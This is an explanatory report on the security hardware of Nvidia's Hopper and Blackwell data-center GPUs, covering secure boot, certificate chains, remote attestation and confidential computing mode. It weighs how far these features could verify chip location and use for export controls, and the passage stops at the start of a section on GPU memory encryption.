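# Security features of Nvidia Hopper and Blackwell data-center GPUs and their use in governing AI chips

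## The chips, the vocabulary and the governance question

Hopper and Blackwell are two generations of graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs for data centers, where companies use them to train and run large AI models. These GPUs also contain security hardware. Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip, and at start-up the chip runs only low-level software that Nvidia has signed. The chip also has a mode that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine, and it can send out a signed report on its own condition. Nvidia built these features so that companies could run sensitive work on rented machines. Policy analysts now want to use them to enforce export controls on AI chips, or to check that countries keep to an agreement on AI. How far that can work depends on what a government can verify with each feature.

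### The chips

| Model | Generation | Year announced |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Hopper | 2022 |
| H200 | Hopper | 2023 |
| B200 | Blackwell | 2024 |
| B300 | Blackwell (Blackwell Ultra) | 2025 |

The H100, the first Hopper GPU, has 80 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts next-generation H100 GPUs, its most powerful chips yet* (2022). The H200 keeps the Hopper design and mainly adds memory, for a total of 141 gigabytes, according to insideHPC's *NVIDIA Announces HGX H200 Systems and Cloud Instances* (2023). TechRadar's *New Blackwell Ultra GPU series is the most powerful AI hardware yet* (2025) reported that Nvidia unveiled Blackwell at its 2024 conference and an upgraded version a year later, for release in the second half of 2025. The upgraded chip, the B300, has 288 gigabytes of memory, 50% more than the B200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell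 Ultra B300* (2025). Nvidia announced in November 2026 that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, had already shipped.

### The vocabulary, by way of a taxi

A passenger takes a taxi whose driver owns the car, controls everything in it, and would profit from a rigged meter. The passenger cannot open the meter, so any evidence that it is accurate has to come from the meter itself. Real meters rely on seals and periodic inspections, but the one in this example is electronic and works somewhat like an Nvidia GPU.

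Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a device's own control processors. In a taxi meter, it turns wheel rotations into a fare. In a GPU, it starts the chip, configures it and enforces its restrictions. The customer's AI program is separate and runs on the GPU's compute cores, so checking the firmware reveals nothing about that program.

A dishonest driver would want to alter the fare program. An inspector can catch this with a cryptographic hash, a function that takes a file of any length and produces a short string of fixed length, for instance 256 bits. If the driver changes one character of the program, its hash will be completely different. Finding any two files that share a 256-bit hash by trial and error would take around 2^128 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. An inspector who has the hash of the approved program can therefore check a meter by comparing two short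 strings instead of reading the program line by line.

She still has to get the approved hash from somewhere and know that it is the right one, which requires a digital signature. The meter's manufacturer holds a secret key and a matching public key. It computes a number, the signature, from the secret key and the hash of a file. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can produce it without the secret key. A valid signature on the fare program shows that the program came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the program is any good, because the signature would still be valid if the manufacturer signed a program that overcharges on Sundays.

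Each meter can also have its own key pair, and the passenger then needs to know that a given public key belongs to a real meter. A certificate is a signed statement that it does. The factory signs the meter's certificate, and head office signs the factory's. This certificate chain ends at a key the passenger already trusts, which for a GPU is Nvidia's.

Every series of checks has to start from something that nobody checks. The entry *roots of trust* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines this as "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". A second definition there adds that such components must be secure by design because everything else relies on them. In the meter, the root of trust would be a small sealed part containing the meter's secret key and its first few lines of code. In Nvidia's GPUs, it is on the chip itself. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with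 Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how it is used to verify the firmware and the key that identifies the GPU. Anyone who relies on the chip's reports therefore relies on Nvidia to have designed and manufactured this part correctly. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider has probably accepted that, but a foreign government might not.

### Secure boot, measurement and attestation

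The meter uses two easily confused security procedures when it starts up. In secure boot, each stage of the start-up sequence checks the signature on the next stage and runs it only if the signature is valid. In measurement, each stage records a hash of the next stage where later stages cannot overwrite it, but this alone does not prevent any stage from running.

A designer would want both secure boot and measurement in the taxi meter. With secure boot alone, the meter will not start on the driver's homemade program, but the passenger, who sees only a lit display, cannot tell whether it is running this year's fare program or an old one with a known fault, since the manufacturer signed both. Measurement alone would let the meter start on the homemade program, though anyone who checked the record would find the wrong hash.

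*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force reference document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives an example of layered attestation. The example device runs start-up code from read-only memory, then a bootloader (the program that loads the operating system), then the core of the operating system. The read-only code measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader measures the operating system. The bootloader must be unable to alter the record about itself, or the scheme fails. The read-only code is the root of trust. Nothing beneath it can measure it, so whoever checks the device has to rely on an outside party, typically the manufacturer, to vouch that the code is sound.

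Nertney and Mandakolathur write that secure boot on Hopper and Blackwell lets only firmware signed by Nvidia run, and that the hardware then blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset. Measurement also depends on this block, because a hash taken at start-up would be of little use if someone could replace the firmware later.

Nvidia added these features over several generations. According to its developer documentation, firmware authentication dates back to the V100, a Volta-generation GPU. The Turing and Ampere generations added firmware encryption and revocation, along with defenses against attackers who induce electrical faults to make a chip skip a check. Hopper added the on-chip root of trust and measured start-up. Proposals to govern chips through their security features tend to start from the H100 because it was Nvidia's first data-center GPU that could give an outsider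 signed evidence of what it was running.

Attestation is the procedure by which the meter reports its measurements to the passenger. The passenger's phone sends the meter a fresh random number. The meter combines this number with its measurements, signs them together with its secret key and sends back the result, called an attestation report. Because the random number is new each time, the driver cannot replay a good report from last month. The phone then acts as the verifier, the person or program that checks the report. It tests the signature and compares the measurements with the manufacturer's list of expected values.

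Birkholz and colleagues separate the verifier from the relying party, who receives the verifier's result and decides what to do about it. In the taxi example, the relying party is the passenger, who decides whether to stay in or get out. This separation keeps a technical finding apart from a decision. They similarly distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of a system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. They also refer to systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", since attestation only compares a device with a list that somebody has to write.

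Nvidia's page on its attestation tools has a heading that promises "absolute trust" in a customer's GPUs. In the description below it, Nvidia makes a much narrower claim, though still a useful one. The check cryptographically proves that the GPU hardware is genuine and runs authentic Nvidia firmware.

The last term is the confidential virtual machine. Cloud providers divide one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer for the customer who rents it. The program that divides the computer, called the hypervisor, can ordinarily read everything inside them. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The operator still manages the virtual machine and can shut it down. Confidential computing mode (CC mode) extends this protection to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions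 Release Notes* also give the firmware versions that CC mode needs on two chips not in the table, the H800 and the H20, which are reduced Hopper chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

### Whom Nvidia built the features for

Nvidia's design assumes that a customer rents a GPU in someone else's data center and does not trust the machine's operator, or would prefer not to have to. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the goals are that the host machine should be unable to read or alter the customer's code and data, and that a device clipped onto the wiring between components should pick up nothing useful. The commercial reasons are privacy laws, such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and the American law on health records, and the value of AI models, whose owners do not want them exposed in the memory of someone else's machine. Companies already encrypted data in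 storage and in transit, but not data in use.

Nvidia's current overview of confidential computing describes several ways to deploy it, from an AI lab that controls a whole dedicated machine to a customer with a single protected container (a packaged application). The tenant controls the protected software in each case. Each deployment also excludes either the infrastructure's owner or the host's privileged software from what the tenant has to trust.

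The tenant wants an accurate result from the check and can take the work elsewhere if the result is bad. A regulator has no work to move and cannot assume that the tenant wants an accurate result. The regulator may suspect the tenant, the machine's owner or both. The suspects have the chip in their building and may want to hide what they are doing with it.

Attestation can be used against the holder of a device. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer ships devices with a valuable machine-learning model inside and wants to keep the model secret, possibly from the customer who bought the device. The manufacturer's server asks for an attestation and releases the model, or the key that decrypts it, only if the device passes. This works because the manufacturer can withhold something the customer needs. An export official ordinarily has nothing comparable to withhold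 once the chip has left the country, so failing the check, or never running it, has no consequence for the owner unless another rule attaches a penalty.

### What governments want to know

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the officials who enforce the restrictions want to know where any given chip is and who is using it. Both questions came up when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him telling the chairman, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was the first time Huang had acknowledged the smuggling of Nvidia's advanced AI chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). AP's *Jensen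 Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he denied Nvidia had knowingly diverted any technology or broken the export rules.

The chairman, Tim Scott, had described the problem more broadly in his opening statement, which appears in full in Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. He spoke of smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access, and cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips over the network in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A reliable location check would expose smuggling, because the chip has moved, but not remote access, because the chip stays at the location declared in the export paperwork.

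The hearing also showed why officials would like evidence from the chips themselves. Huang said that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, in June 2025, after inspections of its data centers raised concerns. Nvidia's staff thought that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes," as Mollman quotes him. According to AP, Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and both it and the Justice Department are still investigating. In-person inspectors can see only what the customer allows. Huang pointed instead to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for GPU fleets, as a tool for detecting smuggled chips.

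If an international agreement on AI limited the training of very large models but not ordinary use, inspectors would face the harder question of what a chip is computing. A GPU training a forbidden model can be the same type as one answering customers' queries, sit in the same rack, run the same firmware and have the same lawful owner.

### Three claims about a chip

These questions come down to three claims, which call for different evidence.

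One claim is that the chip is genuine, meaning the report came from a particular GPU that Nvidia made. The evidence is the secret key in the chip and the certificate that goes with it. In the taxi, the equivalent claim is that the meter came from the factory and has a known serial number.

Another claim is that the chip is in a known state, with approved firmware and the expected settings. The evidence is the measurements in the attestation report, which can be trusted only if the chip is genuine, because anyone can write down a list of correct hashes. For the passenger, this would mean that the meter is running the current fare program and the partition is up.

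The remaining claim is that someone is using the chip in a permitted way, meaning that the location, the user and the computation are all allowed. Nvidia's description of what a GPU check proves covers none of this. A smuggled H100 is still genuine, and if its firmware is up to date it is also in a known state, since moving the chip across a border doesn't change its firmware measurements. The isolation that hides a computation from the machine's operator also hides it from an inspector.

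## How an Nvidia GPU proves what it is: secure boot, identity certificates and remote attestation

Attestation can support two of the three claims, namely that a chip is genuine and that it is in a known state. The evidence builds up in steps, from when an H100 powers on to when a verifier, perhaps in another country, accepts or rejects a signed report. Nvidia has published only parts of the design, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes much of the rest. For that paper, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University intercepted the exchanges between Nvidia's software and an H100 and compared them with the company's papers, talks and patents.

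### From power-on to running firmware

Three control processors inside the H100 matter for attestation: the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the GPU System Processor (GSP) and a security processor called SEC2. Some boards also carry an extra security chip next to the GPU. An Nvidia engineer wrote in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* that the extra chip starts first if the board has one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2.

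The extra chip is a Microchip CEC1736, according to Gu and colleagues. It controls the board's flash memory and checks the signature on the FSP's firmware before loading it. The FSP then checks the firmware again, using code in its own read-only memory. The engineer considers the extra chip the more fundamental root of trust because it starts first. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the FSP as the GPU's internal root of trust. A verifier who suspects the machine's owner should probably rely more on the FSP, since swapping a chip on a circuit board is much easier than altering a circuit inside the GPU.

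The FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the host machine's CPU. It has finished its own secure boot by the time the host loads Nvidia's driver, the program through which the operating system controls the GPU. From then on, the firmware comes from the host. Nvidia usually ships the GSP's firmware with its drivers, in two pieces. The smaller is the "first mutable code", the first code on the GSP that Nvidia can change after manufacture. The larger, the resource manager, initializes the GPU and manages its resources.

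The driver places the first mutable code in ordinary, unprotected memory. It then sends the FSP a message with the code's address, its SHA-384 hash, an RSA public key and a signature. The FSP copies the code, checks the signature and starts the code only if the signature is valid. The first mutable code then loads, checks and starts the resource manager. Because the public key arrives in the same message as the signature, a forger could send a matching key and signature of their own. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't explain how the FSP would detect this, but the FSP presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the chip.

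The machine's owner loads much of the GPU's firmware from an ordinary disk at every start, but cannot run firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. The owner may still be able to choose between signed versions. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* says that rolling back from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported", which could mean anything from a warning to a hardware block.

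SEC2 comes last. In CC mode, it decrypts and checks data entering the GPU. The forum thread indicates that the GSP starts SEC2, but Gu and colleagues could not observe this because the handover happens entirely inside the GPU.

Blackwell may start the GSP differently from Hopper. Gu and colleagues conclude from Nvidia's driver code that on Blackwell SEC2 can also start the GSP, in much the same way as the FSP does. They suspect that Nvidia is moving early security functions into SEC2. The kernel documentation, however, describes one procedure for both generations, in which the FSP starts the GSP with "no SEC2 involvement". It describes this as simpler than the procedure on the previous generation, Ampere, where SEC2 ran the first verified code. *gpu: nova-core: Hopper/Blackwell: add FSP Chain of Trust boot* (2026), a patch for the open-source driver that this documentation covers, also uses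 the FSP for both generations. The accounts are compatible if Blackwell supports both routes. On either route, the GSP runs firmware that Nvidia has signed.

### Which processor signs the report

Nvidia has given at least three accounts of which processor on the GPU handles attestation. In a 2023 talk at its developer conference, two Nvidia presenters said that the FSP sets up CC mode and performs attestation. In the company's patents, SEC2 does both jobs. The engineer on the forum wrote that the GSP's firmware has two partitions for attestation, one that composes the messages and one that signs them.

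Gu and colleagues argue that whether the FSP or SEC2 signs the reports makes no difference to security, because the user has to trust both anyway. That seems right for a tenant. The choice matters more to a government that expects the owner to attack the chip, because a bug in the signing processor's firmware could let the owner forge reports, and an outside reviewer would want to know which firmware to examine.

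For the H100, the GSP is the best guess. The forum answer is the most specific of the three, and the certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted also suggest the GSP, since the device identity certificate corresponds to its read-only start-up code. But the same researchers, drawing on the patents, also write that only SEC2 can read the device identity key, and the published evidence doesn't resolve the question.

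### Five certificates

Nvidia burns a device identity key into fuses in each H100. The key is the private half of an ECC-384 (elliptic-curve) key pair, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). Working out the private key from the public one would take a non-quantum computer about 2^192 steps with the best general methods. Nvidia keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. Outsiders have to trust Nvidia that the copies were destroyed, and anyone who had one could impersonate the chip.

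Five certificates connect a report to Nvidia:

| Certificate | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Its own | The verifier's own copy |
| Model | Root | Nvidia's driver |
| Provisioner | Model | Nvidia's driver |
| Device identity | Provisioner | The GPU |
| Attestation | Device identity | The GPU |

The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it and uses a copy obtained independently. Otherwise, a dishonest operator could install a driver that supplies a fake root and a complete, consistent set of fake certificates beneath it.

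The device identity certificate identifies an individual chip. Nertney writes that a verifier can also fetch it from an Nvidia service by looking up an identifier embedded in the chip. Nvidia can therefore match any valid report to the particular GPU that produced it.

### A signing key that depends on the firmware

The GPU does not sign its reports with the device identity key. It signs them with an attestation key, which it derives from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. In outline:

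attestation key = F(s, m)

Here s is the fused secret, m is the firmware measurements, and F is a one-way function, so nobody can work backwards from the key to s. Nertney writes that the GPU generates the key deterministically at every full reset. An H100 that restarts with the same firmware therefore gets the same attestation key. Changing a single byte of the measured firmware produces an unrelated key.

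The device identity key signs a certificate for whichever attestation key results. The certificate contains an identifier for the firmware, and the verifier checks that this identifier matches the report.

This arrangement limits the damage from a stolen key. Suppose version 1 of the firmware has a bug that lets an attacker extract the attestation key. The attacker can now sign any report, but the certificate for that key identifies version 1. Once Nvidia has fixed the bug in version 2, a verifier can refuse version 1, which makes the stolen key useless. If the chip had used one permanent key, verifiers could never trust its reports again after the theft.

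The scheme fails if altered firmware can read s, because that firmware could then compute the approved firmware's key. The scheme also covers only the firmware measured in m. Gu and colleagues write that "specific firmware measurements" enter the calculation, so changes to other firmware may leave the key unchanged and appear only in the report.

### What is in the report

The report includes the verifier's random one-time number. Nertney gives a minimum length of 128 bits, and the sample command in Nvidia's *Getting Started* guide uses 256. With 128 random bits, the chance that an old report contains the new number is 1 in 2^128.

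The main part of the report lists 64 measurement records. Each contains a hash of a component, its size and a code for the measurement type. A separate block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, which is the start-up firmware in the board's flash memory.

The records cover settings as well as firmware. The FSP accepts commands that change some settings, including CC mode, memory error correction and the configuration of NVLink (Nvidia's fast link between GPUs), without a firmware update. A verifier who saw only firmware hashes would miss these changes.

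The phrase "driver measurements" in Nvidia's documentation is misleading. In another forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user was surprised that the GPU still passed attestation after they loaded a modified Nvidia driver. A reply said that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it. The driver itself runs on the CPU, where the GPU cannot measure it. Evidence about the driver has to come from the CPU's attestation, a separate report signed with a different company's keys.

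### Checking the report

The verifier first checks that each certificate's signature is valid, up to its own copy of the root. It also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to check a certificate's status with its issuer. Nvidia's server returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The response is signed and has its own one-time number, so nobody can substitute a "good" response from before the revocation.

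Next the verifier checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the one-time number. If both checks pass, the report came from a particular Nvidia GPU, which signed it after the verifier asked for it.

The verifier still has to check whether the 64 hashes are the right ones. Nvidia publishes reference manifests for this purpose, one for each version of the VBIOS and one for each version of the driver. An IETF wiki page on the service lists entries such as NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05 (GH100 is Nvidia's name for the Hopper chip). The verifier reads the VBIOS and driver versions in the report and downloads the matching manifests. Each manifest has its own signature and certificates, which the verifier checks in the same way as the GPU's. It then compares the hash in each record with the manifest, which can allow more than one value.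 If any hash is outside the allowed values, the GPU is not in the expected state.

Because the verifier chooses the manifest from the version in the report, the comparison tests only whether the firmware is an unmodified copy of that version. Three-year-old firmware with a well-known bug will still match its manifest. To ensure that the firmware is recent, the verifier also has to check the version numbers against a minimum.

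Nvidia can also withdraw a version by revoking the certificate behind its manifest. Every GPU running that version will then fail the check until its owner updates it. Nvidia marks manifests for pre-release drivers by putting their certificates on hold. According to Nvidia's *Releases* page, GPUs with these drivers used to pass the check on its online service, but since December 2024 they have failed unless the person requesting the check explicitly accepts pre-release software. Nvidia made this change without altering any chip or firmware.

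### Checking locally or through Nvidia

A verifier can run all these checks on their own computer with Nvidia's open-source Attestation SDK, or send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which has been available since July 2023. Nvidia's documentation labels the NRAS option "Most Secure", and Nvidia states that the service itself runs in a protected, attested environment.

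Whether NRAS is the most secure choice depends on who is checking. A local verifier usually runs inside the rented machine, so a tenant has some reason to prefer a remote check. Nertney mentions that a local check without a network connection may rely on outdated revocation data or on a verifier that someone has tampered with. A government that runs the verifier on its own computer in its own building has little to fear from tampering. It might worry more about relying on NRAS, which belongs to the company whose exports it is policing.

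A verifier that checks locally still relies on Nvidia for the root certificate, the manifests and the revocation answers. A government could store the root certificate and the manifests and work offline, but it would not learn about later revocations. Nvidia also announced that NRAS, the manifest service and the revocation service would require an access key from August 15, 2025, so a verifier needs an account with the company. Other firms' verification services don't necessarily remove the reliance on Nvidia. Intel's Trust Authority, for instance, accepts evidence from the CPU and the GPU together, but it evaluates only the CPU part itself and forwards the GPU's report to NRAS.

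NRAS returns a set of signed tokens, which are small files in a standard format. One token gives an overall pass or fail. Another for each GPU contains the details, which Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists one by one. They include:

- whether the report's signature is valid and the one-time number matches
- the status and expiry date of the certificates, with a reason for any revocation
- whether the measurements match the manifests
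- the hardware model, a device identifier, and the driver and VBIOS versions
- whether secure boot is on and whether the GPU's debugging functions are enabled

The list has no entry for the GPU's location, its owner or the program it is running.

Anyone can check Nvidia's signature on a token, so a verifier can pass the token to another agency, which doesn't have to repeat the work or trust the verifier's summary. Each token has an expiry time, and according to Nertney the certificate that NRAS uses to sign it lasts only 24 hours.

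NRAS also collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, according to its privacy notice. The IP address belongs to whoever submits the report, which can be a verifier thousands of miles from the GPU, so it doesn't reliably show where the chip is.

A failed check does not by itself switch anything off. According to Nvidia's SDK documentation, the GPU does not become ready automatically after attestation. The user or the user's management software has to mark it as ready with a separate command, which contains the number 1 and no token from any verifier. Nertney and Mandakolathur write, less precisely, that in CC mode programs can run on the GPU only after attestation has succeeded. A tenant who wants to protect their own data has good reason to run the check first. But the tenant's software appears to enforce the result, so a tenant who didn't care about the result could probably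 skip the check.

### One GPU, four results

Suppose an export official in Washington wants to check an H100 in a data center in Kuala Lumpur, and the operator has agreed to cooperate. The operator turns on CC mode and starts a confidential virtual machine with the GPU attached. The official generates a one-time number and sends it to the operator. The operator's staff pass the number to the GPU, collect the report and the certificates, and send them back. The official then submits everything to NRAS.

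*Approved firmware.* The certificates lead to Nvidia's root, and none of them is revoked. The report has a valid signature and contains the official's number, and all the measurements match, so NRAS returns a pass. The official now knows that a genuine H100 with a particular identity responded after the request was sent, and that it runs an unmodified copy of the firmware version named in the token.

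If the operator edits the GPU's firmware, the edit invalidates Nvidia's signature, and secure boot on a sound chip will not start the firmware. The official in Washington then receives no report and cannot tell whether the cause is altered firmware, a power cut or a refusal. The measurements matter if the operator has found a way around secure boot. The altered firmware then has a different hash, which is not in the manifest, so NRAS returns a fail.

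An operator who alters the firmware could also change the part that writes the report, so that it lists the approved hashes. But the altered firmware's attestation key comes with a certificate that identifies the altered firmware. That identifier does not match the approved hashes in the report, so the verifier rejects the report. This works only if the code that creates the certificate is intact and the key is derived from measurements that include the altered firmware.

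*Revoked certificate.* Nvidia learns that someone has extracted the secret key from this H100 and revokes its device identity certificate. The firmware is fine and the signature is valid, but the OCSP server returns the status "revoked", and NRAS reports a fail. Without the revocation check, the official could not tell the real chip from a program that holds a copy of its key. The H100 itself keeps working. In principle Nvidia could also revoke the certificate of a chip it knew was smuggled, but this would affect the new owner only if they needed to pass a check.

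An operator who sold an H100 last month might replay a good report saved before the sale. The report has a genuine signature, valid certificates and correct measurements, but it fails because it contains last month's one-time number. Editing the number would invalidate the signature.

The operator could also send the old report and the old number directly to NRAS, then forward the resulting token to Washington. According to Nertney, NRAS keeps a record of each number it has processed for a given GPU for 24 hours and rejects repeats. But each server instance keeps its own record, and a report from last month would get past the check because the 24 hours have passed. NRAS would then issue a genuine, fresh token for a chip that is no longer there. The token would show a pass, so the official also has to compare the number in it with the one she sent.

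| Check | Approved firmware | Altered firmware | Revoked certificate | Replayed report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the report | Valid | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Certificate status | Good | Good | Revoked | Good |
| Official's number in the report | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measurements match the manifests | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overall result | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The table treats each check separately and assumes that the altered firmware reports its own hash accurately. In practice, NRAS may stop at the first problem. Nertney describes it returning a short error message for a revoked certificate, without going on to check the measurements. The signature is valid in every column, so the official can learn very little from it alone.

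### Which GPUs can attest, and in which modes

Nvidia's documents seem inconsistent about which GPUs support attestation, mostly because they describe different ways of getting an attestation report from the chip.

Both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can attest in CC mode. NRAS has accepted reports from the H100 since the service opened and from Blackwell since January 2025. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for one GPU as identical on both generations, with the same software and results. The list of NRAS results still describes the GPU as "either AMPERE or HOPPER", but that wording must be out of date. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the Blackwell products with CC mode are the HGX B200 and HGX B300, which are multi-GPU boards, and the RTX PRO 6000, a single card. Hopper systems with eight GPUs have a related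 mode called Protected PCIe, for which Nvidia provides a separate verifier.

Outside CC mode, only Blackwell GPUs appear to support attestation. Nvidia's Corelib software library collects attestation reports from GPUs in ordinary mode, and its documentation lists Blackwell as the only supported architecture. Corelib requires administrator access to the machine and version 1.1.0 of the Attestation SDK, which Nvidia released in February 2026.

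*RPM Installation*, the installation guide for Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, limits attestation outside CC mode to Blackwell and newer GPUs, and lists Hopper as supported "without attestation". If Nvidia had a working method for Hopper in ordinary mode, it would presumably use it there. The SDK's quick-start guide is less clear. For attestation outside CC mode, it requires "a supported NVIDIA GPU", without naming any, and offers Nvidia's general management library as a second way to collect the report. An H100 owner might conclude that this would work for them, but the same SDK's installation instructions assign the management library to CC mode and Corelib to everything else.

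| Route | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| CC mode, one GPU | Yes, NRAS since July 2023 | Yes, NRAS since January 2025 |
| Ordinary mode | No documented method | Yes, through Corelib |
| Fleet Intelligence | Monitoring without attestation | Monitoring with attestation, outside CC mode |

Boards with the extra security chip offer a partial substitute. The Nvidia engineer on the forum wrote that this chip can attest itself and the contents of the flash memory through the server's management system, without involving the host's operating system. Nvidia (2026) documents that these chips' certificates lead to an Nvidia root certificate. A verifier could use this attestation to check the board and its stored firmware, but not the firmware that the driver later loads onto the GPU.

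The difference between the generations is a practical problem for regulators because most proposals to govern chips start from the H100, which has no documented way to produce a GPU attestation report in ordinary mode. Its owner first has to turn on CC mode, which requires a GPU reset, a confidential virtual machine and a CPU that supports one, such as an AMD processor with SEV-SNP or an Intel processor with TDX. If the server has an older CPU without that support, even a cooperative owner can't turn on CC mode.

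## What confidential computing mode protects on Hopper and on Blackwell

In confidential computing (CC) mode, the GPU protects a tenant's work by encrypting data entering and leaving the GPU and blocking the rest of the machine from accessing most of its memory. The protections differ between Hopper and Blackwell, and Nvidia enabled several of them long after their announcement.

Part of the idea for CC mode came from film copy protection. When a PC plays a protected film, an Nvidia GPU keeps the decoded frames in a closed-off area of its memory, and only the display circuits can send them out of that area, to the screen. This protects the film from the PC's owner, much as CC mode protects a tenant's data from the server's owner. Nvidia first tried a partial version of CC mode on the Ampere generation, keeping a tenant's data secret but not their code, and then built the full version into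 the H100.

### The virtual machine and the session keys

A tenant's program starts on the CPU, which prepares the data and sends work to the GPU. If the operator could read the CPU's memory, protecting the GPU would achieve very little, so CC mode depends on a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's driver runs inside this virtual machine, where the operator cannot access it. *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026) lists the suitable processors: Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids from Intel, and Milan, Genoa and Turin from AMD.

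The CPU blocks all outside devices, including the GPU, from the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine can mark some of its memory as shared, but anyone who controls the host can then read that part. Nvidia therefore encrypts all data staged in the shared area, which it calls a bounce buffer.

The driver and the GPU need a key that the operator doesn't have. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that they agree on one through a Diffie-Hellman exchange when the driver opens its session with the GPU's firmware. In the textbook version, the driver picks a secret number a and sends g^a, where g is a public value. The GPU picks a secret number b and sends g^b. Both can then compute the same value:

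(g^b)^a = (g^a)^b = g^(ab)

The arithmetic uses a group in which computing a from g^a is infeasible, so an operator who records both messages cannot compute the key. The operator could try to impersonate each side to the other, so the driver must also authenticate the GPU. On the H100, the session produces 44 keys so that different kinds of traffic use different keys.

### One batch of data, there and back

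Suppose a hospital rents an H100 and runs a diagnostic model on a batch of 1,000 chest scans. The scans start in the confidential virtual machine's private memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023), in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint talk by Nvidia and Microsoft, describe the route from there:

1. The driver encrypts the scans with a session key and writes them to the staging buffer. The operator can read the buffer but sees only ciphertext.
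2. A copy engine, a circuit on the GPU that moves data without using the compute cores, fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, the link between the CPU and the GPU. It decrypts the scans into a protected region of GPU memory.
3. The driver sends the GPU its commands and the program to run, also in encrypted form.
4. The compute cores run the model on the scans in plaintext.
5. A copy engine encrypts the diagnoses and writes them back across PCIe to the staging buffer.
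6. The driver decrypts them into the virtual machine's private memory.

The driver and firmware handle the encryption, so the hospital's programmers can run most existing GPU programs without changes. The extra copying and encryption slow down programs that move a lot of data.

The encryption method is AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The driver also mixes a 96-bit initialization vector into each message and increases it every time, so that the operator can't recognize two identical scans by their ciphertexts. AES-GCM attaches a tag computed from the ciphertext and the key. If the operator flips a bit, the GPU computes a different tag and rejects the message. If the operator records scan 17 and sends it again later, the GPU rejects that too, because it decrypts using its own counter, which has increased since then.

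A counter value must never repeat under the same key. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2^96 − 1 messages, enough for about 2.5 trillion years at a billion messages a second. Yet in its August 2025 release notes, Nvidia (2025) lists running out of values as a known problem that crashes applications in one multi-GPU mode. The notes describe a separate counter for each virtual copy engine, so presumably only some of the 96 bits are used for counting.

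The usual remedy is to replace the key periodically, but according to the same release notes, this did not yet work on Blackwell or in Hopper's multi-GPU mode. Nvidia warned that an attacker with full control of the host could collect ciphertext and try to break the key. In Hopper's multi-GPU mode, a tenant who wanted new keys had to shut down and restart the virtual machine.

### The protected region

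Encrypting the PCIe link would be useless if the operator could read the plaintext from the GPU's memory. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe the barriers that prevent this on Hopper. Most of the GPU's memory is in what Nvidia calls the compute protected region. One hardware firewall blocks the CPU from this region, and another blocks access from other GPUs over NVLink. The compute cores can read and write only inside the region. The copy engines can access memory outside it, but only with encryption on. A buggy or malicious program therefore can't write protected data in plaintext to memory that the operator can read.

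A small part of GPU memory stays outside the protected region, and the CPU can access it freely. This part holds encrypted commands on their way into that region.

CC mode also restricts the operator's less direct routes to the data. Servers usually contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets technicians inspect and repair the machine remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in CC mode gives this controller only basic information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips. The host loses access to over 99% of the H100's control registers, the internal settings software uses to configure the chip.

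The operator can still cut the power or the network, but Nertney and Mandakolathur place such denial-of-service attacks outside the mode's scope. The operator can also see when data crosses the link and roughly how much, and researchers have studied what this reveals.

### Whether the GPU encrypts its own memory

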